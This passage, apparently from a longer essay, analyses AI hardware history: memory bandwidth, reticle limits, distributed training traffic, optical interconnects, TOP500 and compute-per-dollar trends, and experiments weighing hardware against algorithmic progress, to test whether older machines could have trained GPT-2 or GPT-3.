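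Nvidia first used HBM in 2016, in the P100. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the P100's memory bandwidth of 732 gigabytes a second was more than twice that of the previous generation's best data-centre card, although the P100 had half as much memory, 16 gigabytes instead of 32.

The Pentium Pro already placed memory next to the processor in the 1990s, with its cache on a second chip in the same package. But manufacturers at the time could not mass-produce memory stacks and the fine wiring between them, and HBM dates from 2013.

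### The reticle limit

A scanner can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres of the wafer at once, so a chip printed in one exposure can be no larger than 858 square millimetres. Engineers call this the reticle limit, because the mask is also called a reticle. The V100 and the H100, at about 815 square millimetres each, are within about 5 per cent of it.

A designer who wants more transistors than that must either wait for a denser process or join several dies (separately printed pieces of silicon) in one package. Smaller dies also lose less silicon to defects. Nvidia joined two dies in its Blackwell chips of 2024. Its earlier K80 had two dies on one board, but a slow switch connected them and software had to treat them as separate GPUs. Blackwell's connection carries about 10 terabytes a second, more than the memory delivers, and the two dies work as one chip.

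### Memory grows more slowly than arithmetic

Across the 102 Nvidia data-centre chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 130-fold in ten years and bandwidth grows less than eightfold. Among the best chips of each year, both grew faster, with memory doubling about every 2.7 years and arithmetic speed every 1.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covered several manufacturers, found that memory doubled about every four years.

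Gholami and colleagues go back further, to the type of machine used to train LeNet-5, a digit-reading network, in 1998. Over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold.

This record partly supports the old-machines claim. A Pentium Pro performed 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s at its peak and could read 5.3 × 10⁸ bytes a second, so on paper it needed less than half a FLOP per byte to stay busy. It could have used each 32-bit weight only once, as in the GPT-2 example above, without waiting for memory. Memory bandwidth limited old processors much less than it limits an H100, but they were so slow that training needed a very large number of them.

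### Splitting one run over many chips

Developers split a training run in three main ways, and usually combine them.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients so that all copies stay identical.

When a network is split by layers, one chip holds the first few layers, the next chip holds the following ones, and so on. The chips only have to send each other the results at the boundaries between their layers. But the last chip is idle until the first results reach it, and the first chip is idle at the end while the others finish. With *p* chips and a batch cut into *m* pieces, each chip is idle for (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. With eight chips, that is 47 per cent for eight pieces and 10 per cent for 64.

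When a model's layers are split across chips, each chip holds part of every matrix and calculates partial sums, which the chips must add up before they can continue. In a transformer this happens four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Mixture-of-experts models can be split further by putting different parts of a layer on different chips and sending each token to the chip that holds the part that will process it.

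The table shows the traffic for GPT-3, calculated for a copy that processes 100,000 tokens per step with 16-bit numbers.

| Split | What travels | Traffic per step |
|---|---|---|
| By data | gradients of all parameters | about 700 GB into each copy |
| By layers | results at a boundary | about 5 GB across each boundary |
| Within layers | partial sums from all 96 layers | about 1.9 TB into each chip |

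When *N* chips add up the numbers they hold, each chip usually receives 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the data, a formula that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) also uses. The factor is 1.75 for eight chips and almost exactly 2 for eight thousand. Adding chips therefore reduces the arithmetic each one does but not the data it receives, and at some point the traffic takes longer than the arithmetic. Cutting the matrices along both dimensions reduces the traffic per chip, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of chips.

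Rajbhandari and colleagues split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, and the slow links between them kept the V100s below 5 per cent of their peak speed. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, matched each split to the links available. They split individual layers only within a server, where links are fastest, then divided the model by layers between servers and the data across the whole cluster. Running a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, they reached 52 per cent of peak speed. Even with good links, a poor combination of these splits could halve the speed.

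Larger batches would give each chip more work between exchanges, but beyond the critical batch size, additional tokens barely improve each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that with H100-era technology and three months of training, data movement begins to seriously reduce utilisation above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that above about 10³¹ FLOP, delays make the run impossible because steps and layers must run in order. Their model is theoretical and its assumptions are mostly optimistic.

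### Copper, fibre and light inside the package

Faster copper links have to be shorter, because copper loses more of a signal the faster the signal changes. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in AI Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) puts the reach of a plain copper cable at just under one metre when it carries 200 gigabits a second. Nvidia's NVL72 therefore packs 72 GPUs into a single rack and connects them with more than 5,000 copper cables, 3.2 kilometres in all.

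Signals between racks travel as light. A pluggable module, about the size of a finger, contains a laser, a modulator that turns bits into changes in the light, and a detector for incoming light. Suitable glass fibre loses less than 7 per cent of the light per kilometre, so distance inside a building hardly matters. But optical links use more energy than copper. Kohli and Teissier estimate 13.5 picojoules per bit for a standard optical link and 5 for copper. A GPU that sends 7.2 terabits a second, as those in an NVL72 can, would need 97 watts for optical links or 36 for copper.

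Much of that energy is used to get the signal to the module. By NVIDIA's figures, the signal loses 22 decibels between the switch chip and a pluggable module, which leaves less than 1 per cent of its power. Co-packaged optics put the modulators and detectors in the same package as the switch chip, which cuts the loss to about 4 decibels and leaves about 40 per cent of the power.

These switches entered volume production in 2026. In November the cloud company Lambda announced that it had used them to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec, which the companies call the first large-scale deployment (Rojas, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, 2026). Nvidia's competitor Broadcom is still shipping its own switches in limited numbers. Analysts at TrendForce expect low yields of optical parts and a limited supply of advanced packaging to slow growth, according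 to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

The power saving from co-packaged optics is uncertain. Nvidia has advertised 3.5 times better power efficiency, and ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* gives a figure of up to five times for the Quebec installation. Kohli and Teissier estimate that present co-packaged links use about 8 picojoules per bit, an improvement of only 1.7 times for the complete link. Neither side is neutral, since Nvidia sells the switches and Kohli and Teissier favour a different kind of laser.

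Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, doubt that energy per bit is the right measure. A technician can swap a faulty pluggable module, but a fault inside the package may mean replacing the whole package. Yields also multiply, so if a package has 20 optical parts, each with a 99 per cent yield, only 82 per cent of packages work. Nvidia has met part of this objection by keeping the lasers outside the package, in 18 replaceable units per switch. It has also kept the pluggable design, and with Cisco has announced a new module for faster links.

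Links within a rack still normally use copper. Gilad Shainer, who runs Nvidia's networking business, says they need ten times the bandwidth of links between racks. 聯合新聞網's *輝達宣告共同封裝光學進入量產 光通訊打強心針* cites a TrendForce forecast that optical links will begin to spread within racks in 2028–2029. Co-packaged optics came too late to matter for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4.

### A supercomputer network of 1997

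ASCI Red, the Sandia machine with more than 9,000 Pentium Pros, had one of the best networks of its day. The table compares its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between two halves of a machine, with that of the cluster Narayanan and colleagues used. The cluster's figure is the bandwidth used in exchanging gradients, so its network's capacity was at least that high.

| | ASCI Red, 1997 | 3,072 A100s, 2021 | Ratio |
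|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10¹² | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 530,000 |
| Memory | 0.6 TB | 246 TB | 410 |
| Bisection bandwidth | 0.05 TB/s | 13 TB/s or more | 250 or more |

ASCI Red had far less compute, memory and bandwidth in total, but about 2,000 times more bandwidth per FLOP/s. It could have held GPT-2 in memory, and its network would have been fast enough for training, but the arithmetic would have taken 53 years at one-third utilisation.

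A pile of ordinary PCs would have been much worse connected. Training GPT-2 in a year takes about 475,000 Pentium Pros at one-third utilisation. With batches of 512 passages, each step may last 150 seconds. If some 930 PCs share each passage by splitting every layer, each PC has to receive about 1.26 gigabytes per step:

| Link | Speed in one direction | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Ethernet, 1995 | 1.25 MB/s | 1,000 seconds |
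| Fast Ethernet, new in 1995 | 12.5 MB/s | 100 seconds |
| ASCI Red | 400 MB/s | 3 seconds |
| NVLink on the H100, 2022 | 450 GB/s | 0.003 seconds |

Sending the data over ordinary Ethernet would have taken almost seven times the total time available. Splitting the matrices along both dimensions could reduce the traffic by a factor of about 15, but office networks of the time usually shared one line among many PCs, and having twenty PCs on one line would have cancelled the gain.

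The 4,500 special matrix chips imagined for 1995 would do better. Suppose each had 128 megabytes of memory and a link like ASCI Red's. If they held ten copies of GPT-2, with every layer split over 450 chips, exchanging data between chips would take 160 seconds per step, which is again too long. Dividing the 48 layers among groups of nine chips would cut this to about 3 seconds, although the chips would then be idle nearly half the time. Programmers of parallel machines had been splitting matrix products since the late 1960s, so a capable team might have found such an arrangement. The network makes it harder to have trained GPT-2 secretly in the mid-1990s, but does not rule it out.

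For GPT-3, the number of parts becomes the obstacle. Training it in a year takes about 240 V100s or 150 million Pentium Pros. OpenAI used batches of 3.2 million tokens, so each V100 would handle about 13,000 tokens per step, while nearly 50 Pentium Pros would have to share a single token. Kohli and Teissier point out that training has to restart from the last saved state after an error. If each processor, with its memory and link, fails once in 50 years on average, one of the V100s would fail about every two and a half months. One of the Pentium Pros would fail about every ten seconds, or more than 30 times during each step of about 340 seconds.

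## Statistical series: how fast computing grew and what drove it

Most comparisons so far have used single machines, such as ASCI Red or the V100, which may not be typical of their time. Several groups have collected figures on hundreds of machines and calculated growth rates from them. A growth rate helps in judging claims of early AI because it lets us estimate how many years ahead a programme could get by spending more. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, a programme that spends a hundred times as much as anyone else is about ten years ahead. To be thirty years ahead, it would have to spend about a million times as much.

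The usual method is to plot the logarithm of speed against the date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the annual growth, and the doubling time follows from it:

doubling time = log 2 ÷ log (1 + annual growth)

Growth of 36 per cent a year means a doubling every 2.3 years, and 62 per cent means one every 1.4 years. Over a decade, those two rates give a 22-fold and a 127-fold increase.

### The price of a calculation since 1850

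The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest series in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) and published a later version in 2007. He compared the cost of doing a standard set of operations by hand, on mechanical calculators and on electronic computers, including labour and electricity as well as the purchase price. In the century before the Second World War the cost fell by only about a factor of ten. From 1940 to 2001, computing power per dollar grew by about 55 per cent a year. Epoch AI's table of earlier work lists this estimate as a doubling every 1.6 years.

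Nordhaus rated computers mainly by simple instructions per second, but floating-point arithmetic improved more slowly. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that instructions per dollar doubled every 1.7 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 2.3 years. Over thirty years, the first rate gives growth by a factor of about 200,000 and the second about 8,000, so Nordhaus's rate is probably too high for the arithmetic that neural networks need.

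### The TOP500 list

Since June 1993, a group of German and American researchers has published a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. Owners submit their machine's speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, most of them in matrix multiplications, so a Linpack score is a fair guide to how fast a machine could do the arithmetic of a neural network.

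The 500 machines on the first list had a combined speed of a little over 10¹² FLOP/s. The combined speed in November 2026 was 19.57 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). That is a 17-million-fold increase in 33 years, or about 64 per cent a year.

Growth was much faster in the first half of the period. The total rose 10,000-fold between 1993 and 2008, about 85 per cent a year. In November 2020 it was 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2020), so growth since then has averaged 42 per cent a year. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. Owners also began replacing their machines less often at about that time, so the hardware was not the only cause. The list of November 2026 had only 27 new machines,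 the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) explains that companies building AI data centres are buying up memory and other components.

The list also gives rough earliest dates for two of the yardsticks. At one-third utilisation, training GPT-2 in a year requires a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which IBM's BlueGene/L at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, then the leading machine, passed in 2005. GPT-3 requires 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which China's Tianhe-2 passed in 2013. The fastest public machines had enough arithmetic speed to train GPT-2 14 years before it appeared, and GPT-3 seven years before. This supports a modest form of the old-machines claim, one about the 2000s rather than the 1970s.

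### All the computers in the world

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the world's computing capacity in 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. For each kind of device, they multiplied the number in use by its typical performance. Their main series covers general-purpose devices, from pocket calculators to supercomputers. They estimated that the capacity of these devices grew by 58 per cent a year, close to Nordhaus's figure for growth in computing per dollar.

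The table compares their totals with two of the yardsticks, assuming that every device on Earth worked on one training run without losses and that each instruction did one FLOP of useful work.

| Year | World capacity, instructions per second | Time for GPT-3 | Time for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 33 years | 2,100 years |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 years | 140 years |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 12 days | 2.2 years |
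| 2007 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 14 hours | 36 days |

A secret programme in 1986 would have needed more than thirty times the world's general-purpose computing power to train GPT-3 within a year using OpenAI's methods. Even this comparison is generous, because pocket calculators made up about two-fifths of the world total.

Hilbert and López worked largely from sales and production figures, so a secret chip factory would not appear in their data. They also counted special-purpose chips, including graphics processors, in a separate series. Neither omission is nearly large enough to close the gap for 1986. By 2007 the world had plenty of computing power, and the relevant limit was how much one organisation could buy and connect.

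ITPro reports Epoch AI's estimate that 96 large AI data centres had the computing power of 15.8 million H100s in November 2026. That is about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or roughly 2,400 times Hilbert and López's total for 2007, although the two figures measure different things.

### Why careful studies of chips disagree

Epoch AI found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips grew by 36 per cent a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62 per cent for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Both fitted the same kind of line to manufacturers' published peak speeds, so the difference comes from how they chose and grouped the chips.

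Epoch AI now lists over 180 chips, including any used to train a notable model and others clearly built for that purpose. Consumer graphics cards and little-known Chinese chips therefore count as much as an H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to chips that few people use, but their own sample has a similar weakness because it counts each chip model once, regardless of sales. For example, it includes eleven versions of the K20 and K40, two closely related products from the early 2010s.

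The grouping of tensor cores probably matters more. Epoch AI puts ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and tensor arithmetic into separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues take whichever is faster on each chip. Two chips in Epoch AI's table illustrate the effect. Between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, ordinary 16-bit speed grew from 2.1 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 33 per cent a year. The P100 had no tensor cores. With the H100's tensor cores included, the later figure is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ and the growth is 82 per cent a year. If the two kinds of arithmetic are in separate series, the jump from one to the other is in neither. (The separation is also imperfect, since some recent chips, such as the B200, appear in the ordinary series with their tensor speeds.)

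Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of circuit should be grouped together because they compete for the same space on the chip. Their rate is the better measure for someone training a neural network, because the network runs on whichever circuits are fastest. But it covers a period that includes the one-time introduction of tensor cores, so Epoch AI's lower rate is the safer guide to how fast a given kind of circuit improves. Neither rate should be extrapolated back to the 1990s, because neither sample includes a chip from before 2007.

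### Speed per dollar

Estimates that depend on prices are less certain. In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the chips that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate was partly due to researchers moving to better chips as their budgets grew. A year later, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.1 years for a smaller set of AI chips.

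Comparing more recent figures for 16-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that speed per dollar grew 41 per cent a year, against 30 per cent in Epoch AI's work. These estimates are closer than those for speed alone because the fastest chips have become much more expensive. The speed of Nvidia's best chip rose about 69 per cent a year, but its price rose 23 per cent, so its speed per dollar rose about 38 per cent. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their chips out of the speed-per-dollar analysis.

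### The break around 2010

Training compute grew at about the same rate as computing per dollar for most of the history of AI, and then much faster. In its 2022 survey, Epoch AI found that before about 2010 the training compute of important systems doubled roughly every 20 months, a growth rate of 52 per cent a year. Nordhaus's figure for the annual growth of computing per dollar is 55 per cent. So researchers mostly trained larger networks when their usual budget bought a faster computer.

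After the break, training compute doubled about every six months, which is fourfold each year and about a millionfold in ten years. Over the same ten years, chips became between 22 and 127 times faster, depending on which estimate of their rate of improvement one uses. The remaining factor of roughly 8,000 to 50,000 came from using more chips, running them for longer and using more of each chip's capacity.

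The exact date and rate are uncertain. Many people date the change to AlexNet, the image network of 2012, but Epoch AI chose 2010 because some earlier systems already had the same main features. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had earlier found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using only about 15 systems. Epoch AI found a slower rate using more than 120. It also identified a group of very large models, starting around 2015–2016 and mostly from big companies, whose compute doubled only about every ten months, but it was less sure that this group was a separate trend.

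Epoch AI more recently estimated that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. Computing clusters grew more slowly. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues examined 500 AI clusters and found that the speed of the leading ones doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The rest of the growth in training compute has to come from longer runs, higher utilisation or giving one run a larger share of the cluster, and all three have natural limits.

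### From ASCI Red to Colossus

Comparing two machines shows how the gains from manufacturing, chip design and the number of chips multiplied. ASCI Red led the TOP500 list in 1997 with 9,152 Pentium Pros. The leading AI cluster in Pilz and colleagues' data for March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, mostly H100s. The number of operations per transistor per clock tick measures chip design, though it also includes the gain from shorter numbers.

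| | ASCI Red, 1997 | Colossus, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5.5 million | 80 billion | 14,500 |
| Clock speed | 200 MHz | 1.83 GHz | 9 |
| FLOP per transistor per tick | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 37 |
| **Peak speed per chip** | 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | **5 million** |
| Number of chips | 9,152 | 200,000 | 22 |
| **Peak speed of the machine** | 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | **108 million** |

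The first three ratios multiply to 5 million, and multiplying that by 22 gives 108 million. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in transistors per chip accounts for about half the total gain. The increase in the number of chips accounts for only about a sixth, because ASCI Red was already a very large machine.

Colossus is no longer the largest cluster. According to ITPro, the two biggest AI sites in November 2026 were Colossus 2, now owned by SpaceX, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which together had the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s. A cluster with their average computing power would be more than five times as fast as the Colossus of 2025 and about 570 million times as fast as ASCI Red.

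If each machine trained one network for 90 days, Colossus would perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, enough to train GPT-4 about thirty times. ASCI Red would perform 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at one-third utilisation, about 1/200 of the compute used to train GPT-2.

ASCI Red simulated nuclear weapons, while AI researchers worked on much smaller machines. LeNet-5, the digit-reading network of 1998, took two to three days to train on a single 200-megahertz processor. AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Growth in AI training therefore looks quite different when measured from a machine that researchers used. The utilisation figures here are assumptions.

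| | AlexNet, 2012 | 90 days on Colossus, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 620 |
| Number of chips | 2 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 90 days | 16 |
| Utilisation | 33 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.2 |
| **Training compute** | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | **1.2 billion** |

The number of chips is by far the largest factor here. AlexNet used unusually little hardware even for 2012, which exaggerates the contrast. That same year, Google researchers trained a network on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 computers. But such large experiments were rare. The main change after 2012 was that AI developers began to get machines on the scale that weapons laboratories had long had.

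### What the money bought

Making better chips also costs money, but buyers pay for that in the price of the chips. For a buyer, growth in a machine's speed comes from spending more and from getting more speed per dollar.

ASCI Red cost roughly $50 million, or about $100 million in 2025 prices. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, 70 times as much. The cost per chip, including the rest of the machine's hardware, was about $11,000 in 2025 prices for ASCI Red and about $35,000 for Colossus. With ASCI Red's budget, xAI could have bought only about 2,900 chips, less than a third of the number in ASCI Red. Higher spending therefore paid for the entire 22-fold increase in the number of chips and the higher cost of each chip.

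Those 2,900 chips would still have been about 1.5 million times as fast as ASCI Red, so speed per dollar contributed far more than increased spending between 1997 and 2025. Speed per dollar grew by about 66 per cent a year. This is much faster than in the studies of graphics chips because the comparison also covers the rapid growth of the late 1990s and the change from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Since AlexNet, by contrast, most of the growth has come from higher spending. A computer with two GTX 580s cost perhaps $3,000 in 2025 prices. Colossus cost about 2.3 million times as much and was about 62 million times as fast, so each dollar bought only about 27 times as much speed. That is an increase of 29 per cent a year over thirteen years, close to Epoch AI's 30 per cent. If AI developers had kept to AlexNet's budget and training time, a training run in 2025 would have used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹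 FLOP, little more than a hundredth of what GPT-2 needed.

The optics used to make GPT-3's chips were ready in 2007, but large networks did not arrive sooner partly because hardly anyone was willing to spend millions of dollars on training one network. A government or company that was willing could have been several years ahead of the public record without any secret technology. Spending alone could not have produced a lead of decades, because at 1990s computing prices that would have taken a budget many thousands of times larger than those of the weapons laboratories.

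### Peak speeds and real ones

Nearly all the figures for chips are peak speeds from data sheets, and the gap between peak and real speed depends on the task. Epoch AI cites typical ranges of 5 to 20 per cent of peak for common supercomputer work and 20 to 70 per cent for training neural networks. Nvidia's figures also assume a boosted clock speed, which a chip can hold for only a limited time before it gets too hot, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

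The fastest machine on the current TOP500 list is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China. It has a peak of 2.736 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reaches 80 per cent of that on the Linpack benchmark (TOP500, 2026). On another benchmark, HPCG, it reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 1 per cent of its Linpack speed (TOP500, *HPCG*, 2026). HPCG solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so its arithmetic intensity is low and the processors mostly wait for memory. Training a large network resembles Linpack more than HPCG, but the HPCG result shows how far a machine's useful speed can fall below its peak.

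Number formats distort comparisons even more. The TOP500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, while makers of AI chips advertise speeds at 16 bits or fewer. An H100 reaches about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 64 bits, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. That makes it 335,000 times as fast as a Pentium Pro, compared with 5 million times if its 16-bit speed is used. The larger ratio is appropriate for neural networks, since a Pentium Pro gained almost nothing from using shorter numbers, but it would be misleading for weather forecasts. The format also affects comparisons between newer chips. Nvidia's B300 and AMD's best chip of 2025 are almost equal at 16 bits, but AMD's is 63 times as fast at 64 bits.

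### Machines that are not on the list

Entering the TOP500 is voluntary. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several machines in the class of the world's fastest but no longer took part. LineShine, which took first place in June 2026, had not appeared on any earlier list. The supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois also does not take part, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). Most AI data centres are missing as well. Even at their 64-bit speed, the 15.8 million H100-equivalents would outperform all 500 listed machines combined by a factor of about 50.

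Intelligence agencies have no reason to submit scores for classified machines, so a secret computer could have been faster than any on the list. But the list helps us estimate how large such a computer would have had to be. In 1997, a machine a hundred times as fast as ASCI Red would have needed more than 900,000 Pentium Pros. It would have been about eight years ahead of the public record, because BlueGene/L reached the same Linpack speed in 2005. Training GPT-3 in a year would have required a machine another 160 times as fast.

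## Experiments that separate the effect of hardware from that of ideas

Chips and research methods improved over the same years, so growth rates for chips do not show how much of the progress in AI came from hardware. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the method fixed and changing the machine, or the reverse. These experiments bear mainly on the old-machines claim that better ideas would have made up for slow hardware.

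### Old methods on faster machines

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained the same deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples, on a dual-core desktop processor and on Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics card. The card was 13 times as fast for a layer with 0.6 million parameters and 73 times as fast for one with 45 million. At the larger size, training on a million examples took 35 hours on the processor and 29 minutes on the card. A four-layer network of about 100 million parameters took about a day to train on the card, compared with several weeks on the processor. Comparable networks in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

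A 73-fold gain is surprising, since the card's peak speed was only about six times that of the year's best desktop processor. This kind of training takes about ten operations per parameter for each example, so the running times give the speeds the two chips reached. From the smallest layer to the largest, the card's speed rose from 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while the processor's fell from 1.2 × 10¹⁰ to 3.6 × 10⁹. Much of the 73-fold gain therefore came from the processor's poor performance on large matrices. In 2010 Intel engineers tested the same card against a quad-core processor on 14 carefully tuned tasks and found it only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel sold the processors, so it had an interest in a low figure, but a gain of around ten is probably closer to what the card's hardware offered.

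Even that gain required new software. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, the arithmetic took only 0.5 per cent of the time, and the rest was spent moving data to and from the card. They solved this by keeping all the parameters on the card throughout training.

AlexNet, a 2012 image network, is a less clear case because its designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, changed several things at once. They trained 60 million parameters on 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection only a few years old. In that year's ImageNet competition, the network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. One of their tests isolates part of the hardware's effect. A network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, trained on one graphics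 card instead of two, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. The second card accounts for a small part of the 11-point lead, although training without any graphics card would have taken months.

### More hardware without better results

In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network on unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos, and some of its artificial neurons responded mainly to faces or cats (*Building high level features*). Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with three servers, each holding four consumer graphics cards (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days, and its best neuron told faces from other pictures with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for guessing.

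The small system kept up with Google's cores, which had several times the combined peak speed of its twelve cards, because it had a few fast chips with good connections. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending the gradients of 250 million parameters over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a card could compute them in milliseconds per image, so they bought InfiniBand links, which were made for supercomputers. They also rearranged the network's neurons into blocks so that the cards could process them as ordinary matrix products, which more than doubled the speed.

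Coates and colleagues then used all 16 of their servers to train a network of 11 billion parameters for about three days, and it did worse than their smaller network. Its best neurons recognised faces with 86.5 per cent accuracy instead of 88.2, upper bodies with 74.5 instead of 80.2, and cats with 69.4 instead of 73.0. At the speeds they report, this run used up to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some twenty times as much as AlexNet. Tuning helped only slightly, and they thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms. For a few years around 2013, some researchers had more computing power than they knew how to use. A secret programme with a very large machine would have faced the same difficulty, without help from the thousands of outside researchers who eventually solved it.

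### The digit reader of 1989, trained again

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcode digits. It had only about 1,000 neurons and learned from 7,291 small grey images, but Andrej Karpathy finds in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) that the work reads much like a modern paper. He rebuilt the network and trained it in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original three days on a Sun workstation.

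That factor understates how much hardware had improved. The training run takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the laptop worked at 7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a small fraction of its peak. The network is too small, and processes too few images at a time, to use a modern chip fully. Karpathy expected that processing many images together on a data-centre GPU would speed up training by another factor of about 100.

He then kept the network the same size and changed the methods. A newer optimiser and a different measure of error cut the test error from 4.09 per cent to 3.59. Randomly shifting the training images by a pixel, to give the network more varied examples, cut it to 2.19. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and a simpler response function for each neuron cut it to 1.59. He also tried both sets of methods on a larger collection of images.

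| Methods | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| 2022 | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| 2022 | 50,000 | 1.25% |

On the original number of images, modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors, and seven times as much data removed about a third. (The 1989 images were no longer available, so Karpathy shrank those of a similar collection. His error rates are comparable with one another but not with LeCun's.)

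The better methods needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, which would have taken the Sun workstation about ten days instead of three. LeCun's group could have waited that long. For a small, well-defined task, the claim that old machines could have done more with better methods is correct. People in 1989 could have had a clearly better digit reader on the hardware they owned, though it would still have read only digits.

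### Where a factor of 22,000 comes from

The usual estimate of how much ideas contributed is much larger for language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and concluded that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If that factor applied to McCarthy's claim, it would almost close the 30,000-fold gap between the compute a late-1970s supercomputer could deliver in ten years and the compute used to train GPT-2.

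Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those gains experimentally. In tests called ablations, they replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The loss is lower when the network gives the correct next token a higher probability. At the target loss of 5.3, the network's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, compared with roughly 20 for GPT-2 on similar text.

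Most components made little difference. A better way of marking each token's position made training 1.44 times as efficient, a newer optimiser 1.67 times, and moving a step that keeps the numbers in a suitable range 1.87 times. Changing the schedule for the size of the corrections had almost no effect. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the pre-transformer network described below, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

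They could not easily test everything at this size, so they took three more gains from the literature: a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, at most 3 from better training text, and about 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total gain they can account for to about 76, which is smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 290.

### An advantage that grows with compute

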